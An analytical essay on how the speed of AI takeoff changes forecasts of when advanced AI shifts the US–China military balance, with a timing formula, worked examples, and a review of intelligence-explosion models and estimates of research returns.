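# How AI takeoff speed changes forecasts of the military balance

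## What takeoff speed and military balance mean

Takeoff speed is the pace at which artificial intelligence would go from matching skilled humans to far exceeding them. Nobody has observed such a transition, and some researchers doubt it will happen. Anyone forecasting military power in a world with advanced AI still has to assume something about takeoff speed, because it determines what armed forces would already have when the strongest systems arrived.

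Suppose two analysts both expect AI to reach human level in 2032. The first thinks it would take another six months to become vastly superhuman, and the second thinks it would take ten years. The first expects the military balance between the United States and China to depend on what superhuman systems can do in 2033 or soon after. The second expects both countries to spend a decade buying, testing and absorbing systems about as able as good human staff, and bases the date of the change in the balance on how quickly they do so. Their dates for that change can easily differ by five years, even though they agree about 2032.

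### Where the interval starts and ends

Human-level AI, which most writers call artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The takeoff interval is the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and a takeoff is fast if this interval is short.

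Both ends are less clearly defined than this suggests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, lists eight definitions of AGI in current use. One compares AI with a typical worker in most professions. Another compares it with the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task, a much higher standard that AI might meet years later. Superintelligence is also loosely defined. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as surpassing the brightest human minds in all domains, "or even" the combined intelligence of humanity, two thresholds that are far apart.

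A figure for takeoff means little unless its endpoints are stated. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a modelling paper on restraint in AI development, the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed. It starts with a model that automates machine-learning engineering, which may well come before human-level AI, and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every domain, which may fall short of superintelligence. The 18 months therefore cover a different interval from the one between human-level AI and superintelligence.

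Takeoff may have no clear starting date. AI could stay superb at some tasks and poor at others for years. Sarma and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities in cybersecurity or biology may arrive before AGI under any definition, so military effects could come before AGI too. They also cite wargames from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

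### Two meanings of "slow"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known ranges for takeoff speed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, he defined a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. He was concerned with how much people could do in that time. A slow takeoff leaves time for treaties and new institutions. In a moderate takeoff, governments can apply existing tools to the problem but have little chance to build new ones. In a fast takeoff, people have only what they prepared beforehand.

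The "moderate" category is too wide for military forecasters because it includes intervals of both six months and six years. An army can do very little in six months, but in six years it might retrain much of its staff and replace a good part of its software. For a defence ministry, whether an interval is short depends on how long its forces need to put new systems to use.

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different test, based on economic output. As quoted by AI Impacts, a research group, it counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (A similar condition puts an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.) At 3 per cent annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff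 by Christiano's definition would be an extraordinary boom for the world as a whole.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* uses a simple case to show how quickly AI could arrive and still pass the test. In this case, AI substitutes perfectly for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays constant at 100, total output follows the path below.

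| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling runs from year 4 to year 5. Total output almost doubles over the four years before it, and ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year in human output would complete the doubling. This takeoff therefore counts as slow, or very nearly so. Yet AI goes from about 1 per cent of human output to parity in those four years, which is less time than most armed forces would need to develop and field a major new aircraft. For the first two years, an economist watching total output would see nothing very odd.

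The two tests also measure different things. Christiano's test doesn't refer to human-level AI or superintelligence, so it sets no minimum on the takeoff interval. Sarma and colleagues note that the tests can give different results if capabilities grow quickly inside laboratories before anyone deploys them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, objects to measuring takeoff by economic output. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he predicts that world output will stay on trend until the world ends abruptly, because regulation and bureaucracy keep useful inventions out of the economy. As an example, he says that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that paperwork causes the rest of the delay.

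This point matters for military questions even if one doesn't share his expectation of the end. A classified programme can change who would win a war long before it noticeably raises output. Capability is therefore a better measure of takeoff here than output, so the takeoff interval is the time between two levels of capability.

### Speed, smoothness and starting date

People also confuse how fast a takeoff is, how smooth it is and when it begins. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* complains that readers take "slow takeoff" to mean a long wait. Christiano meant nearly the opposite, because he thought weaker AI would transform the world before superintelligence existed. The start date is a separate question. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for an early start followed by a gradual climb, and argues that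 an early start makes the gradual climb more likely.

Smooth progress can be very quick. A capability that doubles every month becomes about a thousand times greater in ten months without ever jumping. AI might also jump to human level after a single insight and then stall there. Sarma and colleagues describe a position in which shortages of hardware, data or theoretical ideas delay true superintelligence until a decade or more after AI can fully automate research and development.

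The smoothness of AI takeoff matters to military forecasts mainly because it affects how much warning there is. Christiano argues that a slightly worse AI will come before any incredibly intelligent one, and that its military capabilities would be almost as great. If so, the military balance will shift in steps that intelligence services can see, and a rival with slightly worse AI will be only slightly weaker. Yudkowsky agrees that a slightly worse AI will come first, but calls the claim about its military capabilities a "massively invalid reasoning step". He points out that an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical in Chicago, it was almost critical but produced far less power. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added only a little to earlier AI techniques but still broke the trend in playing strength.

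In some military cases, a small technical improvement could make a large strategic difference. A system that finds all ten of an enemy's missile submarines is only a small technical improvement on one that finds nine, but the tenth submarine may be the enemy's whole deterrent. Christiano thinks the historical record favours gradual change, but he grants that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception, which makes his view harder to apply to the military balance. I think the main question in this disagreement is which military tasks pay off only past a threshold. The answer depends as much on oceans, radars and computer networks as on AI.

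### What it means for the balance to shift

A military balance is a judgement about which side would win a war and which could get its way by threatening one. It is relative, so a country can improve its forces every year and still fall behind a rival that improves faster. It also depends on the war, because a navy that controls its own coast may be ineffective a thousand miles away. The balance shift is the date by which advanced AI has clearly changed which great power would win a conflict or could coerce others by threatening one.

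It is hard to establish that one side is clearly ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that current methods of assessing its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead. One might enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent was already inside its networks. Relative strength could therefore change well before either side recognises it, so a forecaster should say whether a date refers to the change or to its recognition.

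Shifts in the military balance differ in size as well as timing. At the low end, one side gains a marginal edge, such as quicker intelligence analysis, better maintenance, or staff work that takes an hour instead of a week. This improves its odds, but changes the likely winner only if the two sides were already close. Conventional superiority is a much larger shift, in which the stronger side could expect to defeat its rival's non-nuclear forces. The rival might still be able to respond with nuclear weapons, and a war might still be a terrible idea.

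A decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for superiority great enough to allow complete world domination, ranks above both. The labels for the lower grades are rough, and the borders between them are open to argument. Amadori and colleagues use "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage and could neutralise its opponents' defences cheaply and at little risk. Proponents suggest means such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences that undermine mutual assured destruction, and vast coordinated swarms of drones. The paper collects these proposals from other writers and does not test whether any of them would work. It also describes a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work without ever producing military technology that lets one actor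 prevail over all the others.

A power need not reach all three grades of advantage at the same time. A forecaster might reasonably expect one power to have a marginal edge in 2033 and conventional superiority in 2037, but probably never a decisive strategic advantage. Someone who believes in the dominance doctrine and a short takeoff interval might expect all three within a single year. Both could report that "the balance shifts in the mid-2030s" while disagreeing about how large the advantage will become and how quickly.

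### Lag, delay and lead

The integration lag is the time from human-level AI to its use across armed forces on a scale that shifts the military balance. It covers purchasing, testing, retraining and the slow process of changing how a headquarters works. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' point that even the most brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production and be put into practice.

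Civilian history is only a loose guide to how long armies will take to adopt AI. According to studies cited by Sarma and colleagues, productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot is far easier than rewiring a factory, and adopting AI in an army is probably more like rewiring a factory. Very capable AI might also help armies adopt it, though, so the delay could be shorter than in the past.

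The conversion delay is the time from superintelligence to military power that a state can use, and it would vary with the kind of power. A cyberattack might need little more than software and a decision to launch it, while a drone fleet needs factories, materials, and people or machines to run them. The conversion delay and the integration lag start from different points, and the takeoff interval determines their relative timing.

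A lead is how far a rival trails the frontrunner, in calendar time. If one country reaches a given level of AI in January and its rival reaches the same level in October, the lead is nine months. The military advantage from that lead depends on how fast the frontrunner's systems improve while the rival catches up.

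## How the takeoff interval changes the forecast date

Advanced AI could shift the military balance by two routes. On the integration route, armed forces adopt human-level AI on a large scale, and this makes one side's forces clearly stronger. On the superintelligence route, a state turns superintelligence into usable military power, perhaps without reorganising its forces.

Mitre (2025) made much the same distinction in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. A "wonder weapon", such as a cyber capability that disables an enemy's means of cyber retaliation in one strike, could emerge suddenly. A "systemic shift" would come as militaries adopted AGI at scale, and might change whether hiding beats searching, or whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones. Mitre attributes both to AGI, but his definition of AGI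 includes superhuman systems.

A simple formula turns the two routes into a date. It is a deliberate simplification, not a published model. The first balance shift comes at the earlier of these dates:

- **Integration route:** the date of human-level AI, plus the integration lag.
- **Superintelligence route:** the date of human-level AI, plus the takeoff interval, plus the conversion delay.

Let *H* be the date of human-level AI, *L* the integration lag, *T* the takeoff interval and *C* the conversion delay. The first shift comes at *H* + *L* or *H* + *T* + *C*, whichever is earlier.

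The formula assumes that each route produces a shift, which Katzke and Futerman (2024) give reasons to doubt in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that a state might gain from AGI by spreading it through its economy, but that if the spread were gradual, other states could probably keep rough military parity by doing the same. They think superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid leap in military capability and also undermined nuclear deterrents. A decisive advantage is a much higher bar than a balance shift, so their argument doesn't rule out a shift after slow progress, but it does mean that the formula's date is conditional on a shift happening.

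### The break-even interval

Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI arrives in 2030, the integration lag is six years and the conversion delay is two years. If the takeoff interval is ten years, the integration route finishes in 2036 and the superintelligence route in 2042, so the first shift comes in 2036.

If the interval is one year, superintelligence exists in 2031 and yields usable military power in 2033, three years before armed forces finish integrating human-level systems. The first shift in the military balance therefore comes in 2033, so cutting the interval by nine years makes the shift only three years earlier.

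The two routes shift the military balance at the same time if the takeoff interval is four years, which is the integration lag minus the conversion delay. Above this break-even interval, armed forces finish integrating human-level AI before superintelligence can affect the balance, so the first shift comes in 2036 whether takeoff lasts five years or fifty. Below it, each year added to the takeoff delays the first shift by a year.

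The break-even interval depends on estimates that have little to do with AI research. Someone who thinks armed forces need 15 years to absorb human-level AI, and that superintelligence would yield military power within one year, has a break-even interval of 14 years. Almost any disagreement about takeoff speed affects this person's forecast. Someone who expects an integration lag of three years and a conversion delay of two has a break-even interval of one year, and can ignore most of those disagreements. If the conversion delay is as long as the integration lag, perhaps because new weapons need new factories, the superintelligence route can't come first, so takeoff speed doesn't affect the date of the first shift.

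### A second shift after a long interval

A long takeoff interval only delays superintelligence. In the ten-year example, the superintelligence route finishes in 2042, six years after the first shift, and the balance may then shift again. The gap between the two shifts is the takeoff interval minus the break-even interval. With a five-year takeoff interval, the gap would be one year, and observers would probably see the two shifts as a single upheaval.

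The two shifts might favour different countries. Mitre argues that the history of military innovation suggests the ability to adopt a technology matters more than being first to the breakthrough. If that pattern continues, the 2036 shift would favour the country with better procurement offices and more adaptable officers, even if another country had trained the best model. The 2042 shift might favour the country that reached superintelligence first. One country could gain from both shifts, or the second could undo the first. A forecast that gives a single year for "when AI changes the balance" leaves out the possibility of a reversal.

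After a one-year takeoff, the forces would complete their original integration plan in 2036, three years after the superintelligence route had shifted the balance. The later date probably matters little, because by then the forces would have dropped the plan or would be fitting far better systems into it.

### Which date stays fixed

All of these dates assume human-level AI in 2030. A forecaster might instead assume superintelligence in 2040 and work backward. A ten-year interval then puts human-level AI in 2030, and the first shift still comes in 2036. A one-year interval puts human-level AI in 2039. Integration would take until 2045, so the first shift would come through the superintelligence route, in 2042.

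The shift now comes earlier when takeoff is slower. The table gives the date of the first shift under each starting assumption, with the lag and delay unchanged.

| Takeoff interval | First shift if human-level AI arrives in 2030 | First shift if superintelligence arrives in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2033 | 2042 |
| 2 years | 2034 | 2042 |
| 4 years | 2036 | 2042 |
| 6 years | 2036 | 2040 |
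| 10 years | 2036 | 2036 |

The break-even interval is four years in both columns. If the date of human-level AI is fixed, a longer takeoff delays the shift, but only while the interval is below four years. If the date of superintelligence is fixed, a longer takeoff brings the shift forward, but only when the interval is above four years. Two analysts who agree on the lag, the delay and the formula can therefore disagree about whether a slow takeoff helps a country that wants more time, because they fix different dates.

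Christiano's reasoning matches the right-hand column. In 2018 he argued that the main disagreement about takeoff concerns the years before superintelligence, and that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world more, and sooner. In a fast takeoff, as he describes it, weaker systems matter little before superintelligence arrives, and economic growth jumps from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without a period at 30 per cent.

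Christiano applies the same argument to military power. He argues that if an AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, then someone could have spent less money earlier on a weaker system, gained a fairly large military advantage, and used it to take what the later developer owned. On this view, a forecaster who watches only for superintelligence will miss the first shift in the military balance.

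Yudkowsky objects to how Christiano compares slow and fast takeoffs. He says the date at which superintelligence becomes reachable isn't fixed, because it depends on how one thinks intelligence scales. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects later, counting from today, than people who expect a fast one. Under a slow takeoff, AI has a larger impact "sooner" only relative to the arrival of superintelligence. In the graph Yudkowsky thinks is correct, the slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast curve peaks, climbs gradually and peaks later.

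In an illustrative fast takeoff, human-level AI arrives in 2039 and superintelligence in 2040, and the military balance first shifts in 2042. In the slow case, which follows Yudkowsky's graph, human-level AI arrives in 2038 and superintelligence ten years later. Integration finishes in 2044, so the first shift comes two years later than in the fast case. The slow takeoff would bring an earlier shift only if human-level AI arrived before 2036, more than three years earlier than in the fast case. Christiano's conclusion holds for the military balance only if slow takeoffs start that much earlier.

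It is unclear whether a smooth takeoff would bring advanced AI sooner than a sharp one. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* tentatively supports Christiano's view that it would. It argues that in a smooth takeoff developers use AI to advance AI development throughout, which should bring everything forward, whereas in a sharp one they don't seriously apply AI to their own work until near the end.

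Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, compares fast and slow takeoffs from a shared starting point: by mid-2028, AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries and robotics. She fixes that date only to make the comparison clear. She says a slower takeoff probably goes with a later starting point, which would push the slow case later, as in Yudkowsky's graph.

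*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* links an early start to a slow takeoff through the supply of computing hardware. If there is less spare hardware now than there will be later, a software advance today can use less of it at once, and progress should be more gradual. These arguments all describe mechanisms, and none gives the number of years needed for the comparison.

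Under Christiano's economic test, a takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before it starts doubling every year. If human-level AI arrives in 2030 and yearly doublings start at about the same time, a slow takeoff would require output to be booming from about 2026. A forecaster who expects human-level AI in 2030 but sees ordinary growth in the meantime therefore has some reason to give more weight to a fast takeoff. This is a loose check, because yearly doublings might begin long after human-level AI arrives.

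### What averages hide

Most forecasters would give some chance to several takeoff intervals. Suppose again that human-level AI arrives in 2030, and that a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance to an interval of one year, 30 per cent to four years and 40 per cent to ten. Under the formula, the first shift comes three, six and six years after human-level AI, respectively. The weighted mean is 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.1 years, which puts the first shift in 2035.

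The forecaster sees a 30 per cent chance of a shift in 2033 and a 70 per cent chance of one in 2036. The average date is about 2035, but none of the cases has a shift in that year. A defence ministry that prepared for 2035 would be two years late if the shift came in 2033 and a year early if it came in 2036, and being late is likely to be worse.

Averaging the intervals before using the formula gives a different wrong answer. The mean interval is 5.5 years, which is above the break-even interval, so the formula puts the shift in 2036 and leaves out the 30 per cent chance that it happens in 2033. Long takeoffs don't offset short ones, because a short takeoff brings the first shift forward but a long one can't delay it past the date when armed forces finish integrating human-level AI.

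For the same reason, some disagreements about takeoff speed matter much more than others. If the forecaster replaces the ten-year case with a thirty-year one, the mean interval rises from 5.5 years to 13.5 and the second shift moves from 2042 to 2062, but the mean time to the first shift stays at 5.1 years. The change in the second date matters to anyone planning submarines or alliances. If the forecaster instead replaces the one-year case with a three-month one, the early shift comes nine months sooner. Someone interested only in the first shift should therefore look for evidence that separates very short intervals from moderately short ones.

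The results also depend on which date is fixed. If superintelligence is fixed at 2040 and the intervals keep the same weights, there is a 40 per cent chance of a shift in 2036 and a 60 per cent chance of one in 2042. The earlier date now comes from the ten-year takeoff, so a planner worried about being caught unprepared has most reason to worry about the slow takeoff.

### Where the formula breaks

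The formula starts counting the integration lag on the day human-level AI appears, but armed forces will start the work before then. Rendall and colleagues describe the automation of warfare as an existing trend that a race for advanced AI would accelerate. If by 2030 a military has built secure networks, sorted its data and trained enough staff to save two years of later work, its remaining lag is four years. The integration route then finishes in 2034, and the break-even interval falls to two years. Weaker AI might even shift the balance before 2030, a result the formula cannot produce.

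A related problem comes from the definition of human-level AI. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that the people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean a milder version of it, which makes their takeoff intervals look longer than they would under a stricter definition. (Tom Davidson's estimates in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* also change with the starting point, and short takeoffs become less likely when he counts from the automation of AI research instead of the wider economy.)

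Changing only the definition of human-level AI can move the forecast. Suppose human-level AI, strictly defined, arrives in 2030 and superintelligence in 2032. With the usual six-year lag and two-year delay, the first shift comes in 2034 by the superintelligence route. If the forecaster adopts a milder definition that is met in 2027 but keeps the six-year lag, the formula gives 2033 by the integration route. That lag was estimated for more capable systems, so it should be lengthened to nine years when the starting point moves three years earlier.

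The integration lag may also shrink as AI improves. Christiano expects weak AI to be slow to deploy, powerful AI to be fast, and systems in between to take an intermediate time. If integration goes twice as fast once superintelligence exists, then with a takeoff interval of three years, armed forces would finish half of their six years' work by 2033 and the rest by mid-2034. The superintelligence route would take until 2035. Integration now comes first because the break-even interval has fallen from four years to two. The sharp bend at four years also disappears, and between two and six years, each extra year of takeoff now delays the first shift by six months.

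Yudkowsky's view that regulation and bureaucracy cause most delays supports the opposite conclusion. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what would happen if AI took over much of the world's research, gives his view some support. The paper argues that people and institutions would struggle to keep pace with a tenfold acceleration in technology, and compares their position to living through the changes of the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that rate, a six-year procurement programme would span sixty years of progress at the old pace, and an army could finish integrating systems that were already long out of date. The paper does allow that superintelligent advisers might help a good deal with decisions. They could draft a procurement contract in seconds, but a legislature would still vote on the defence budget only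 once a year unless somebody changed the rules.

The takeoff interval and the conversion delay may not be independent. In the fast takeoff that Planned Obsolescence describes, AI improves its own software until it is vastly superhuman, all within months, while physical technology hardly advances. People who hold this view expect superintelligence to close that gap in months, weeks or days. If they are wrong, a fast takeoff would leave a state with far better designs but much the same factories as a year earlier. If the conversion delay in the one-year example rises to five years, the first shift moves from 2033 to 2036, and the rapid takeoff does not bring it forward at all.

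In the slow version, AI has to automate the physical side of its own production before progress can accelerate. More industry would then already be automated by the time superintelligence arrived, which might shorten the conversion delay and bring the second shift closer to the first.

Finally, capabilities won't arrive in every field at once. Forethought expects progress to accelerate most where researchers can advance by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics and computer science, and less where they depend on slow or expensive experiments. Rendall and colleagues warn that this unevenness could lead AI short of superintelligence to miss things in a crisis that people grasp intuitively. A system could be superhuman at finding software flaws and still give poor advice about what an opposing government will tolerate.

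One response is to run the formula separately for each kind of military task. Suppose that AI reaches human level in cyber operations in 2028 and that forces need two years to integrate it. Suppose also that takeoff to superintelligence would last three years and conversion another six months. The shift in cyber operations then comes in 2030, through integration. For hunting submarines, suppose that AI reaches human level in 2032, that integration takes ten years because it needs new ships and sensors, and that takeoff again lasts three years but conversion takes four. The shift then comes in 2039, through superintelligence. The two shifts come nine years apart and by different routes, even though the takeoff interval is the same.

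## How long the takeoff interval might be

The timing formula depends on the length of the takeoff interval, which nobody can measure in advance. Most recent attempts to estimate it start from the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress would accelerate sharply because AI automates AI research, without more or better chips. Software here covers algorithms, training data, code and the way a laboratory runs its research. Software would be the most likely reason for a very short takeoff interval, because a laboratory can use a better AI model to help design the next one almost at once, while a chip factory takes years to build.

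### The feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge a laboratory's research workforce and the larger workforce builds better AI systems.

Suppose a laboratory's AI can do everything its human researchers do. The laboratory runs as many copies as its chips allow, and the copies find a way to run the same model on half the computing power. The laboratory can then run twice as many copies, which should find the next improvement sooner. A more capable model has a similar effect if it does the work of several weaker ones.

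As soon as AI can match expert researchers, one company could run the equivalent of millions of them, compared with the thousands of people that leading AI companies employ now. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models, which may be optimistic.

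Diminishing returns slow the feedback loop. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, steady progress has required more and more researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued from the available data that feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. The outcome depends on how fast the research workforce grows compared with how fast the remaining problems get harder.

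### The equation behind *r*

Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for this contest, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI software:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here *A* is the quality of the software, *E* is the effective amount of research labour, and the left-hand side is the speed at which quality improves. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software gets better.

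Once AI does all the research, research labour (*E*) grows in proportion to software quality (*A*), because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run. Replacing *E* with a multiple of *A* gives a percentage growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so each improvement raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β and lowers it if λ is smaller.

The returns to research effort, *r*, are λ divided by β. When *r* is exactly 1, the two forces cancel out and software keeps improving at a constant percentage rate. Above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. Below 1, software still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

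The table shows how much these paths differ if β is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes four and a half months.

| *r* | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 10.3 months | 29 months | 11.4 years |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 11 days | 1.5 years |

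Chan and colleagues take their estimates of *r* from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent ranges are much wider: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three ranges include values at which progress would slow down after full automation.

Across the subfields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Progress reaches ten times today's pace after eight or nine doublings, which take about 17 months in total if the first takes four and a half months.

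The 17-month estimate depends heavily on how long the first doubling takes. It assumes four and a half months, an estimate of how long training efficiency currently takes to double through software alone. Forethought's 2025 paper used a slower rate, roughly a threefold gain each year, which implies a doubling time of about seven and a half months and would stretch the 17 months to 29. The interval could also be shorter, because the calculation starts at today's pace and millions of new AI researchers might raise that pace on arrival. If they tripled it immediately, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace in a little over four months.

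The value of λ also looks high. With λ at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) describes the same equation with λ at no more than 1, because researchers working simultaneously duplicate and obstruct one another's work. If λ is 1 and *r* keeps its average value, β falls to 0.72 and the tenfold acceleration takes 23 months. Forecasters who agree on *r*, which determines whether progress accelerates, can therefore still disagree about how fast it accelerates.

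### Why 17 months is not the takeoff interval

The 17 months begin when AI does all AI research. Chan and colleagues expect this to happen before AI can do most other work, because AI research is largely digital, has many clear measures of success and is run by companies with strong incentives to automate it. Human-level AI might come later, perhaps during the acceleration.

The calculation also ends when progress reaches ten times today's pace, rather than when AI reaches a superintelligent level of ability. By then software quality has grown about 400-fold, and nobody knows whether software that much better would be superintelligent. Ord points out that models of this kind mostly describe growing efficiency, which yields more copies of researchers of the same ability. He calls this a "labour explosion" and thinks it may set a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself smarter.

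If *r* stays well above 1, the missing endpoint hardly matters. With the average exponents, the equation gives about 16 months to reach superintelligence if that requires software 100 times better than at full automation, and 19 months if it requires software a million times better.

If *r* is 1, a 100-fold improvement takes two and a half years and a million-fold improvement takes seven and a half. A forecaster who doubts that progress will accelerate therefore needs a much better estimate of how much improvement superintelligence requires than one who expects acceleration.

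Acceleration cannot last forever, because *r* must fall below 1 as software approaches the limits of computation and physics. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates how far away those limits are. Davidson and Houlden interviewed people about how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become, then asked others to review the results. In a later discussion, one of the two authors agreed that their uncertainty should have been much wider, with more weight on really dramatic explosions. If the limits are close, progress could stall before superintelligence even after a rapid start.

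### What could slow the loop

The estimates of *r* come from years in which AI companies were rapidly buying more computing power. Some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have come from the extra chips or depended on them. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, *r* might be lower than the historical data suggest.

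Most estimates could also be too low because they leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools. They count researchers by the number of people who have published papers in a field, a crude measure that could bias the estimates in either direction. And economists have tested these equations mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, so they may not hold for a workforce that doubles every few weeks.

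A high *r* wouldn't be enough for a software intelligence explosion if laboratories ran short of computing power for experiments. Researchers usually test an idea on a small model before using it in a large one. If a convincing test must grow in proportion to the largest models, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can't run many more tests, even with a thousand times more researchers. More efficient algorithms don't solve this by themselves, because they also increase the effective size of the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, this constraint would rule out a software intelligence explosion.

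It is unclear whether tests have to grow like that. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and a huge AI workforce might get better at it. I think this is the most important open question about the loop, because if tests do have to grow, the loop could stop altogether, while most of the other limits would probably only slow it.

Data limits progress more unevenly across fields. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that know more than they do. In mathematics and programming, laboratories already get around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks. AI research suits that method fairly well, since an AI system can change some code, run it and check whether the result improves. Feedback in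 biology is slower and noisier, so AI may master AI research long before it is superhuman at everything.

A few tasks that are hard to automate could have a disproportionate effect on how long research takes. If a project has 100 equally long steps that must happen one after another, and AI makes 80 of them instantaneous, the project takes a fifth as long. Making another 19 instantaneous cuts it to a hundredth of its original length, a further 20-fold speedup. Theoretical work by Davidson and others, which Chan and colleagues cite, finds that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could still produce explosive growth. Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

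Experiments also take time, and the largest training runs can last three months or more. Laboratories could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient, but it is unclear how much time either method would save.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses simulations to show why waiting for tests to finish limits even a very intelligent researcher. More intelligent agents in the simulations choose good ideas to test more often, but each test takes the same time whoever runs it. An agent that made the best choice 90 per cent of the time finished up to 8.9 times faster than one that did so 10 per cent of the time. Always making the best choice made the agent at most 12 per cent faster still.

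The perfect agent needed about 9 units of time in a digital setting and 902 in a physical one. Most of that gap comes from Luuk's decision to make physical tests take 100 times as long, so the simulation illustrates the limit but doesn't measure its size. AI research is digital work, where the limit is weakest.

### The time around the loop

Ord's main point is that the equation behind this delay must stop describing reality at some stage. With the average exponents, it gives a tenfold pace after 17 months and infinitely good software after 19, a point mathematicians call a singularity. No one expects infinitely good software, so the equation must fail some time before then.

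In practice, feedback comes in steps, in which a laboratory trains a model, the model helps design its successor, and the laboratory trains that successor. Ord calls the time one cycle takes the generation time. He proves that progress can't become infinite by any fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the generation time has a minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into a year, however much each one adds.

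Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, imagined AI researchers running on computers that they themselves were improving. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until the number of doublings becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. If no doubling can take less than six months, only four doublings fit into those four years, and the computers end up 16 times faster.

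(Ord also uses the letter *r*, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both versions of *r* have a threshold of 1, and with the average figures both come to about 1.39, but only because β happens to be so close to 1.)

Ord thinks an explosion might well go through several phases. Human researchers first produce steady exponential growth. AI then takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so growth speeds up. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes steady again at a much faster rate, and it finally slows as the software nears its limits.

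This makes the most extreme takeoffs less likely, but it doesn't make a long one likely. If superintelligence is ten generations beyond human-level AI, and each generation takes at least three months, the takeoff interval is at least two and a half years. If the minimum is one month, the interval could be as short as ten months. Ord warns that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would produce a decade's worth of human-led progress every year.

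### Published estimates of the interval

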